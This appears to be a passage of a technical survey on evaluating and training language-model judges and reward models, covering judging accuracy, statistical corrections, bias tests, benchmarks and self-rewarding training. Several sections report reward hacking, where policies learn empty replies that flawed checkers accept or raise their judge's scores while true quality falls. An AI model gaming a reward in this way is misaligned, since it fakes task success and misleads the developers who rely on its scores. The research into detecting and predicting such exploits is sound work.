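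Alternating between the two kinds of training gave higher average accuracy than generation training at every model size (22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%). At 7B it also removed most of the losses, scoring 68.0% on AMC and 17.7% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 65.3% and 18.1% for generation training. Meituan added a similar self-judging phase to LongCat's training and reports that the model learned to answer faster. A developer with an answer key therefore has a reason to train a model to judge even if it only cares about the answers.

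### Better solvers are usually better judges

When different models are compared, however, the better answerers also seem to be the better judges. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on questions about general knowledge, mathematics and science. Each model answered the questions, then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong. Qwen2.5-7B solved 50.3% of the questions and chose the right answer in 60.0% of the pairs. RRM-32B, a larger model trained as a judge, scored 83.7% and 80.2%. Across all twelve models, the two scores have a correlation of about 0.90.

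Knowing the answer clearly helps. When the researchers put the correct answer in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's judging accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.6%. But the models often failed to use what they knew. Sun and colleagues call this the solve-to-judge gap and define it as

P(j = 0 | s = 1)

which is the probability that a model judges a pair wrongly (j = 0) given that it solved the question correctly (s = 1). The average gap ranged from 13.9% for the best model to 37.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. A judge that chose at random would have a gap of 50%.

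In one example, Qwen2.5-7B solved a math problem correctly but misjudged two answers to it. The point (4, 7) lies on the graph of y = 3f(2x) + 1, and the task is to find a point on y = f(x) and add its coordinates. Substituting x = 4 gives 7 = 3f(8) + 1, so f(8) = 2, the point is (8, 2) and the sum is 10. As a judge, the model approved an answer that halved the 4 instead of doubling it and arrived at (2, 2), and it rejected the answer that gave 10. In its rationale, it went through the steps of both answers but did not solve the problem again itself.

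Part of the gap comes from luck. Qwen2.5-7B's gap was largest, at 44.5%, on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each. It solved only 32.0% of them, and guessing alone would give 25%, so it probably guessed many of its correct answers. Luck is a much weaker explanation for the 33.7% gap on the mathematics problems, where guessing rarely works.

Researchers noticed this mismatch in earlier models. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language tasks. On ten of them, at least one of the models was better than people at writing a response but worse at picking the right one from a list. *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as judges of trivia answers. Even on questions the models had answered correctly themselves, they gave the right verdict only 80–90% of the time. These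 models are several generations old and the figures don't describe current ones, but the later studies found the same kind of failure.

Judging isn't necessarily harder than answering. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models checked their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems step by step, and they judged a higher share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But this takes little skill. If 70% of the steps are correct, a judge that approves every step is right 70% of the time, so any real skill at finding errors would put it ahead.

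### Solving a question and judging it

A model that solves more questions overall may still be no better at judging the questions it can solve. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven judges on 21 tasks. Models that answered better overall also tended to judge better, and each model's judging looked much better on the questions it could answer. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B had a judging score (F1, which combines precision and recall) of 88.8 on questions it had answered correctly and 32.7 on the rest.

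Most of that difference came from the judges' tendency to approve answers. On average, they called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than the answers were correct. An easy question is one that both the judge and the model being judged tend to answer correctly, so a judge that approves almost everything will be right on easy questions without using its own knowledge.

To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues calculated a partial correlation. For each question, G records whether the judge could answer it, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the answer it was judging was correct. With r for the ordinary correlation between two of these, the relation between G and J after allowing for A is

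r(G,J | A) = [r(G,J) − r(G,A) · r(J,A)] / √[(1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²)]

Across eleven judges and three datasets, the association between answering a question correctly and correctly judging someone else's answer to it was below 0.3 in 25 of the 33 cases and never above 0.5. A model's ability to answer a question is therefore a rather weak predictor of whether it will judge another answer correctly.

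Lin and colleagues then gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference, which raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. Some of that rise is automatic, because a judge that compares answers with its own will usually judge correctly when its own answer is correct. On MMLU-Pro, the method improved judging only for models that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly. A weaker model rejects correct answers because they differ from its own wrong ones.

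On advanced proofs, even comparisons between models show a weaker link between answering well and judging well. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) tested eleven models and settings, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 31 doctoral-level problems. A judge got credit for rejecting a flawed proof only if it also located and explained the error properly. Models that were better at writing proofs tended to be better at rejecting flawed ones (rank correlation 0.78) but worse at accepting valid ones (−0.49), and proof-writing skill correlated only weakly with the overall judging score (0.21).

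The models that wrote better proofs were mostly stricter judges, so they caught more flawed proofs but also rejected more valid ones. GPT-5.5 at its highest setting wrote the best proofs but accepted only 53% of the valid proofs it judged. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of the valid proofs but caught only 47% of the flawed ones. A developer who chose a judge only by how well it writes proofs would not know whether to expect it to reject valid proofs or accept flawed ones.

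### Why the correlation says little about training

A model's size and pretraining data affect both how well it answers and how well it judges. A larger model has learned more mathematics, which it can use to solve a problem or to check a solution. Generation training is a much narrower change. It makes correct answers more likely when the prompt is a question, but the model may behave quite differently when prompted to judge a finished answer.

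Before the extra training, Chen and colleagues' larger models were better at both solving problems and judging answers, and the 7B model's judging accuracy was almost 19 points higher than the 1.5B model's. Yet generation training changed the 1.5B model's judging accuracy by only 0.37 points and lowered the 3B model's. The link between solving and judging across model sizes did not predict how training would affect any one model.

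The relation between solving and judging also depends on how hard the problems are. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested 15 models as judges on 4,444 problems. On easy problems, being a better solver made little difference, because most of the models already judged well. On medium-difficulty problems, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On hard problems, it improved only up to a limit. A model that has learned to solve more easy problems may therefore be no better at judging than before.

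Zhou and colleagues also found that judges had more trouble detecting the errors of strong models than those of weak ones. This matters when a model judges its own answers during training. As its answers improve, its remaining mistakes are less obvious, so it has to become a better judge just to catch the same share of them.

Sun and colleagues came closest to a direct test of whether rewarding a judge for solving questions makes it a better judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to solve each question first and then choose between two answers, with up to 0.5 points for its solution and 0.5 for its verdict. They also tried each reward alone. The table shows the results on questions with a known answer.

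| Reward during training | Judging accuracy | Solve-to-judge gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 37.3% |
| Own solution only | 53.4% | 44.5% |
| Verdict only | 62.5% | 30.4% |
| Both | 65.5% | 21.1% |

Rewarding only the solution made the model a worse judge, even though it wrote that solution immediately before its verdict. Rewarding both the solution and the verdict worked best, so solving does help when the model is also rewarded for using its solution.

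Sun and colleagues call their method self-evolving because it does not train the model to imitate a stronger one, but the corrections still came from outside the model. The researchers used answer keys where these existed. For tasks such as creative writing, people had marked the better answer, and a separate reward model scored the policy's own attempt.

### Judging ability that is already there

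If generation training adds little judging ability, much of the ability that verification training brings out may already be in the model. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict the scores that a judge will give its answers. They showed Qwen3-4B-Base, which had not been through post-training, a few examples of the format. The model wrote an answer and then predicted how GPT-5.4 would rate it from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

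The researchers measured agreement as (1 − MAE/9)², where MAE is the average size of the error over the five ratings. The untrained model scored 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a set of varied requests, an average error of about 1.8 points per rating. It scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other sets of open-ended requests.

The researchers then trained the model by repeating two steps. In the first, the model answered prompts and predicted its ratings, and they used GRPO to reward it for good answers (with a weight of 0.7) and accurate predictions (0.3). In the second, they replaced the model's predictions with GPT-5.4's actual ratings and trained it only on those numbers, not on the text of the answers. After 15 rounds with the same 160 prompts, agreement on HelpSteer2 had risen to 0.73, which corresponds to an error of about 1.3 points. A comparison model trained using only the first step, on about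 5,000 prompts, reached 0.68.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model already had most of the skill, because so few prompts would probably not be enough to teach it from nothing. The training still took more work than one might expect from so few prompts, because the model answered them again in every round and GPT-5.4 rated the new answers. The starting score may also exaggerate what the untrained model could do. Ratings near the middle of the judge's range are common, so a model can do much better than chance by predicting a typical rating every time. The untrained model was indeed less accurate when GPT-5.4 gave very high or very low ratings, though training reduced this weakness.

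The trained model also agreed better with two judges it had not trained on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so it had learned more than the habits of GPT-5.4. But all three judges are language models and may share biases. A model can learn to predict that a judge will give the tidy £35 reply a 9 without learning that the coat costs £36. The study did not compare the model's predictions with human ratings, and it trained each version only once.

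## How to measure a judge

How well a model answers only weakly predicts how well it judges, so developers have to test the judge itself. The test that takes the fewest resources is to compare the judge's verdicts with reference labels on a fixed set of answers. The most resource-intensive test is to train a policy on the judge's scores and measure how good the policy becomes.

### Agreement, kappa and the two kinds of error

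Suppose people have labelled 100 answers as good and 100 as bad, and a judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 good answers | 90 | 10 |
| 100 bad answers | 30 | 70 |

The judge agrees with the labels on 160 of the 200 answers, an accuracy of 80%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa allows for it:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

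Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from a judge that accepted the same number of answers at random. This judge accepted 120 of the 200 answers, or 60%. Random verdicts at that rate would match 60% of the good labels and 40% of the bad ones, so p_e is 0.5 and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

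Suppose a judge accepts 90 of 100 good answers and 30 of 100 bad ones, so it makes three times as many mistakes on bad answers as on good ones. Sensitivity and specificity show this difference. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge accepts, here 0.9, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects, here 0.7. Many papers call sensitivity "recall" and pair it with precision, the share of accepted answers that are good, here 90 out of 120, or 75%.

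Accuracy and kappa also depend on the mix of answers. If 180 of the 200 answers were good and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its accuracy would rise to 88% while its kappa fell to 0.47. On that set, a judge that accepted everything would have an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0. Sensitivity and specificity would not change, and neither would Youden's J, which combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

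J is 0.6 for this judge whatever the mix. With pass-or-fail rewards, J also equals the share of the training signal that remains after random errors.

### Correcting a judge's average

The same judge now grades a new batch and accepts 66% of it. The share of good answers is probably not 66%, because the judge has rejected some good answers and accepted some bad ones. With p for the acceptance rate, θ for the true share of good answers, q₁ for sensitivity and q₀ for specificity,

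p = θ · q₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 60%

As a check, if 60 of 100 answers are good, the judge accepts 54 of those and 12 of the other 40, for a total of 66.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. With these error rates, the raw score is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are good and too low when more are. The raw score also understates the differences between models. Two models with 40% and 60% good answers would score 54% and 66%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

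The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because q₁ and q₀ are themselves estimates. Its variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of new answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled bad and good ones. With 1,000 new answers and the 200 labels above, the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. If people had instead labelled 200 of the new answers directly, the interval would run from about 53% to 67%, with no judge at all.

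Spending human labels on the new batch often works better than using the same labels for the correction. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can do better. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. None was accurate enough, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

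The correction is more useful when a developer can reuse the labels on many batches. It stays valid when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. That share should change as a policy improves. Lee and colleagues show that several rival methods lose their accuracy when the share changes in this way.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by J, so its estimate becomes unreliable when a judge is close to guessing. If a judge accepts 55% of good answers and 45% of bad ones, J is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the acceptance rate moves the estimate by ten points. A small labelled set also makes the estimate unreliable, because dividing by J magnifies errors in q₁ and q₀ too.

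The correction also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the labelled answers and the new ones. Lee and colleagues warn that length, style or the type of prompt could cause this, and suggest measuring the error rates separately for, say, short and long answers. They also treat human labels as the truth, which is doubtful on questions of taste.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting a judge's verdicts can make a comparison less accurate when the correction uses one set of error rates for both models. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the corrected estimate put it 33.0 points behind. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate ran from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind, so it excluded zero even though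 Gemma was the more accurate model. The shared error rates did not fit both models, because Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++, a different method, did better. It takes the average human label on a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the new answers and on that sample, making a smaller adjustment when the judge is worse. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points.

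Fiedler recommends reporting J for every model, along with the difference in J between models and its uncertainty. A clear difference in J is a good reason to distrust the comparison, but the comparison can still be wrong without one. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, a difference that could have been due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the corrected estimate put Gemma 8.9 points behind, again with an interval that excluded zero.

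A policy in training poses the same problem, because after a few hundred updates it is no longer the model whose answers people labelled. If the policy has learned to exploit the judge, the judge accepts more of its bad answers, and a correction that uses the specificity measured on the old answers will overstate the policy's quality.

Even when the correction works, it applies only to averages. In the example, it implies that 12 of every 66 accepted answers are bad, but not which ones. It therefore can't fix the individual verdicts that GRPO and DPO use, though it can help a developer monitor a policy's progress.

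### Changing only the order or the length

Some tests need no reference labels, because they check whether a verdict changes when it shouldn't. To test for position bias, the researcher shows the judge each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time, and counts how often the verdict changes.

The direction of the changes matters too. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders. It chooses the same answer both times in 80 pairs, whichever answer is first in 15, and whichever is second in 5. It contradicts itself on 20% of the pairs and leans towards the first position. If the split were 10 and 10, it would contradict itself just as often but show no position bias. Some judges give different verdicts when asked the identical question twice, so a careful test also repeats the original order to see how many changes come from randomness alone.

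A length test keeps the content the same and changes the number of words. For the coat question, the researcher could pad the wrong answer, £35, with sentences that restate the question, and leave the correct answer, £36, as it is. If the judge switches from £36 to £35, the padding has changed its verdict. Padding the correct answer in a second run helps to separate bias from confusion. A judge that favours length will make more mistakes when the wrong answer is padded and fewer when the correct one is, while a judge that is only confused by long texts will make more mistakes in both runs.

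Changing only an answer's length is harder than changing only the order of the answers, because extra words can make an answer clearer or more tedious. A person should therefore check that the padding hasn't changed which answer is better. Order and length tests can reveal faults that don't show up in an accuracy score, as they did for the judges that Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested. Other benchmarks apply the same idea to style, typing errors and paraphrases.

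Developers can also use the order swap during training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and discarded the pair if the verdicts contradicted each other. This removes many errors caused by position, but a judge that prefers the £35 answer in both orders passes the check.

The same researchers also tried to train their judges to be consistent by adding a bonus to the reward, but the bonus had no effect. A correct verdict earned 1 point, or 2 if most of the judge's verdicts on that pair were correct in both orders. But GRPO compares only verdicts on the same pair in the same order, so the bonus doubled every non-zero reward in a group. Rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 became 2, 2, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases.

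### Rule-based verifiers need testing too

A program that compares an answer with an answer key does not favor long or tidy replies, but its verdicts still need checking. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used programs of this kind on mathematics. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets and collected two answers to each question from a range of models. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels, which agreed with human judgments on a sample of 1,000 answers (kappa = 0.93).

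All three programs had a precision above 99% on answers from a strong reasoning model, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right. But their average recall on these answers was only 86%, so they rejected about one correct answer in seven. Recall fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. On a separate set of science questions, one program accepted only 47% of correct answers.

Most of the correct answers that a checker rejects are written differently from the answer key. The key may have 90° where the policy writes 0.5π, or "3 hours" where the policy writes "180 minutes". Programmers can add a rule for each case, but they can't foresee them all. Recall was lower on answers from stronger models, probably because those models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. A checker that works well at the start of training may therefore reject more correct answers as the policy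 improves.

These errors affect training. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO twice, once with only a rule-based program as the judge and once with a small language model added to recheck the answers the program rejected. At its best, the first policy averaged 55.0% on six mathematics tests, and the second averaged 57.3%. Rechecking lengthened training by about a quarter, but giving the rule-based run more computing time did not close the gap. On the science questions, where the program missed more correct answers, the gap was 3.6 points.

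The researchers then replaced the small model with a version fine-tuned to check answers. On the answers the program had rejected, the new checker did better on the usual measures, with 73% precision (up from 68%) and 62% recall (up from 49%). Yet it was worse to train on. The policy peaked at only 55.6% because it learned to write replies that the checker accepted although they solved nothing.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

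*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, includes the largest comparison of judges' test scores with training results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. In the first five areas, the reward model scores one good answer and three bad ones, and gets credit if the good one scores highest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For questions with several good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, the reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another.

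Malik and colleagues checked the benchmark against two uses of a reward model. The first is best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one, with no training involved. They had a fixed model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven standard tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick one. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average score of the answers it picked, so the benchmark is a good guide for this use.

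They also used 17 reward models to train a policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training. The best-of-16 and PPO columns in the table come from different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
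|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, closely matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Weak, closely matched to the policy | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on a different model (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The benchmark did not help to pick the best of the nine strong reward models for training. Their benchmark scores differ by almost 19 points, but the scores of the policies trained with them differ by only 1.2. The model that scored highest of the nine on the benchmark produced a policy that scored 59.8, and the one that scored second-lowest produced the best policy, at 60.7, though differences this small may be due to chance.

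The benchmark did identify very bad reward models. Malik and colleagues made the three weak ones deliberately, by training them on data with reversed preferences. The worst one lowered the policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0.

The five reward models in the last two rows show the bigger risk. Malik and colleagues call them off-policy because they started from a different model than the policy did or learned from different prompts. The three built on Llama had the best benchmark and best-of-16 scores of all 17, yet they barely improved the policy. Across the five, the ranking after PPO was the exact reverse of the benchmark ranking, though five is a small number. A developer who picked the top-scoring reward model would have got a policy that scored 54.5, almost where it started, instead of about 60. The researchers advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own starting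 model rather than download the reward model itself.

Best-of-N sampling and PPO use a judge differently. In best-of-N sampling, the judge only has to choose among 16 answers from an unchanged model. In PPO, training keeps moving the policy towards answers that score well, so the judge soon has to score answers unlike those in any benchmark. That would explain why the results diverge, but not why the starting model matters so much. The experiment also used a single 8-billion-parameter policy, and three older benchmarks gave the same misleadingly high scores to the off-policy models. The correlation of 0.87 is also limited, because the researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. With stronger models, so many of the 16 answers were correct that the choice made little difference.

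### Judges that reason and judges that only choose

Raychev and colleagues asked whether static accuracy predicts training results for generative reward models. They used short stories, which have no answer key. Their reference was their own judge, Gold, which they trained from Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, counting the story with more votes as better. On 1,000 other pairs, Gold agreed with the votes 79% of the time.

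Gold then labelled about 22,000 more pairs, and the researchers used these labels to train smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict and were trained with GRPO, while others gave only a verdict and were trained to imitate Gold's labels directly. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with Gold more often on new pairs of human-written stories.

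The researchers next used the judges to train policies with DPO, generating new pairs of stories from the current policy as training went on. They saved sample stories every 10 steps, and Gold compared these to give each policy an Elo rating, as used in chess, at each stage. A lead of 126 points means winning about 67% of comparisons. The table shows how much higher the policy's Elo rating peaked with a verdict-only judge than with a reasoning judge of the same size.

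| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with verdict-only judge (Elo) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The verdict-only judge produced the better policy in seven of the eight settings, with an average lead of 126 points. Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty in the comparisons between stories, and a second training run could have come out differently.

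Higher static accuracy also didn't always mean a better policy when the researchers compared versions of a single judge. They saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that agreed with Gold 79.2% of the time produced a better policy than the final version, which agreed 82.3% of the time.

Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by 130 points on average, compared with 60 for the other policies. In one run, the policy's rating from Gold dropped from 803 to 501 over 140 steps while its rating from the judge training it kept rising, which is the usual sign of reward hacking. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the reasoning judges, which were rewarded only for their verdicts, not their reasons, may have learned reasoning that works for human stories but not for the policy's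 stories, though they did not test this. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the worse results.

A more serious objection is that "better" here means better according to Gold. Gold is a verdict-only Qwen3 model, so it may miss the same flaws as the verdict-only judges. Its 79% agreement with Reddit votes was measured on stories written by people, and nobody checked whether it can rank stories written by a policy that has trained for hundreds of steps. Stories could also be formulaic and still get high ratings from Gold. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best stage of verdict-only training had the same opening line.

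The researchers also tried a second judge, the much larger Qwen3-235B, on 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It preferred the story from verdict-only training in 42 of them, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 63%. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate advantage either way. The second judge also belongs to the same model family as the first, and no people rated the stories.

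The result therefore doesn't establish that verdict-only judges train better writers. It is stronger evidence that a judge can agree with Gold more often on a fixed set of stories and still train a policy that Gold rates lower. Gold supplied the labels for the accuracy test and also rated the finished policies, so a change of evaluator can't explain why the two rankings disagreed.

Huang and colleagues found a partly similar pattern in mathematics. Every checker that wrote out its reasoning easily accepted some kinds of meaningless reply, while checkers that gave only a verdict were much harder to fool. A policy trained with a verdict-only checker showed no sign of reward hacking. The two kinds of checker also differed in other ways, so this comparison has the same weakness.

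### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

If accuracy doesn't predict what will happen in training, a more specific measurement might. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit first, before training began. Their idea is that GRPO can reinforce a bad kind of reply only if the policy sometimes writes it and the judge sometimes accepts it. They multiply the two rates to get what they call exposure:

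exposure = N × (how often the policy writes it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Exposure is the expected number of rewards that this kind of reply earns per training step at the start, where N is the number of answers in each step. Lyu and colleagues used N = 256. At that size, a reply that makes up 4% of the policy's answers and that the judge accepts half the time earns about 5 rewards per step. A reply that makes up only 0.3% of the answers and that the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about 0.7. A test of the judge alone would rank the second reply as the greater risk, although the first earns about seven times as many rewards.

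Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of reply that contain no solution but that earlier work had shown some judges to accept. They measured how often each judge accepted each kind on 471 mathematics problems, and sampled 4,000 answers from the starting policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to see how often it wrote them. It almost never did so without further training, and only 19 of about 175,000 answers fell into any of the 14 kinds. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on examples in which each kind made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the total. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that a kind that was rare in one version was common in another while the judge stayed the same.

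They then trained the policy in 36 runs with seven judges. They counted a kind of reply as exploited once the share of test answers that were of that kind and wrongly accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two checks in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the kind with the highest exposure was exploited first. The kind the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs, and the kind the policy wrote most often in only two.

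Ten further runs tested predictions that the researchers had recorded in advance. In six of them, the researchers planted two kinds of reply, chosen so that exposure predicted one would be exploited first and either the judge's acceptance rate or the policy's writing rate predicted the other. Exposure was right all six times and also predicted roughly when the exploitation would begin. In the other four runs, a rule automatically rejected one kind of reply, as if a developer had fixed that flaw. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited reply in three of these runs, while the judge's acceptance rate did so in none.

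The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict which kinds of reply would be exploited. Lyu and colleagues calculated how often each measure would rank an exploited kind of reply above an unexploited one, where guessing would give 50%. Exposure scored 97%, and the judge's acceptance rate alone scored 94%. Ranking less accurate judges as more exploitable scored 38%, so the more accurate judges were, if anything, exploited more.

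Lyu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned checker from Huang and colleagues' training runs with the model it came from, and the comparison explains the puzzling result of those runs. The fine-tuned checker was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% versus 93.3%), but it accepted some of the empty replies much more often. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned checker in all three runs and the original model in only one.

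Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. This follows from how GRPO calculates Ψ. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers early in training, so an accepted answer stood out from its group and received a Ψ of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted about two-thirds, and an accepted answer received only 0.7 to 0.8. A developer who tests a judge only on easy training problems could miss the vulnerability.

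Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a second kind of reply that had low exposure at the start later replaced the first. The replacement was usually one that the judge accepted more often. Fixing the top-ranked flaw may also gain little time. In two runs where the researchers blocked the kind of reply that had taken over before, another took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the original exploit had begun.

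The evidence comes from one small policy, one type of mathematics problem and flaws that the researchers had planted. Without planted flaws, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. The method can rank the flaws a developer has already listed but can't find others, and a larger policy may discover kinds of reply that nobody thought to test.

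## Training a judge on its own assessments of its judgments

Retraining a judge requires examples of judgments labeled as better or worse. The judge can label them itself by writing several judgments of the same answer and comparing them. It can then learn from these comparisons, without new labels from people or a stronger model. But a model that misses a mistake when it judges an answer may miss it again when it reviews the judgment.

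### One model that answers and judges

The approach grew out of Self-Rewarding, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024). In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Yuan and colleagues wanted a judge that could improve along with the policy, so they used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both policy and judge.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging. Both sets came from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations in which people had ranked several answers to each request. The rankings came without written reasons, so the researchers had a model write judgments and kept those whose scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. The model's initial training as a judge therefore relied on human labels.

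After that, the model produced its own training data. It answered each new prompt four times and scored each answer three times, using a rubric that awards up to five points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. Yuan and colleagues averaged the three scores, paired each prompt's highest-scoring answer with its lowest-scoring one, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They repeated the process once with the updated model and more prompts. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942.

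None of these pairs contains a judgment, so after the initial fine-tuning, the training directly targets only the model's answers. Any change in its judging is a side effect.

The answers did improve. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each answer, and later versions beat an ordinary fine-tuned model by growing margins. But the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which may explain part of the rise in win rate. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%.

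Judging also improved, as the model's agreement with human rankings of pairs rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is itself a form of instruction following, so a model that follows instructions better also judges better. This fits other researchers' finding that skill at answering partly transfers to judging. But the 3-point gain in agreement is small compared with the gain from the initial judging examples, which had raised it from 65.1% to 78.7%.

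### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off eventually, and tested only one model. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) ran a similar self-judging method for three rounds as a baseline. With a version of Llama 3 8B, the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for answer length, rose from 20.3% to 21.8% and then fell to 16.9%. With Zephyr 7B, it fell in both the second and third rounds. Every round used the same prompts, which may have made the decline worse.

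Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, first released in 2024, that Self-Rewarding trains the model to answer but not to judge, so the model soon stops improving or starts to exploit errors in its own judgments. They therefore train the model to judge as well.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, offer a different explanation, which follows from the way DPO changes the model's parameters. For a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the gradient of the DPO loss is

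∇L = −β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · [∇ log π(y_w) − ∇ log π(y_l)]

Here β is a constant, π is the probability the model gives to an answer, and r̂ measures how far training has separated the two answers. The bracket is the difference between the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the direction that makes the rejected one more likely. If the two answers are nearly the same, the directions nearly cancel and the model learns almost nothing. This happens in Self-Rewarding because the model's worst answers improve along with its best ones. In a run with Llama 3.1 8B, the gap between GPT-4o-mini's quality scores for chosen and rejected answers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

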